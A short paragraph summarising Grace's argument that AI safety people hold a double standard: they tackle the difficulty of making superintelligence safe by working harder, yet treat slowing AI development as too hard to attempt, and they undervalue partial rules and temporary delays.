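Grace thinks people in AI safety have applied a double standard. They responded to the enormous difficulty of making superintelligence safe by working harder, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. She sees no obvious reason to think slowing AI down is harder than making superintelligence safe. She also suspects they tend to dismiss any rule that can't stop every dangerous project, or any delay that can't last forever, as worthless. The value of a one-year delay depends on what researchers can achieve in that year, which might be a lot or very little.
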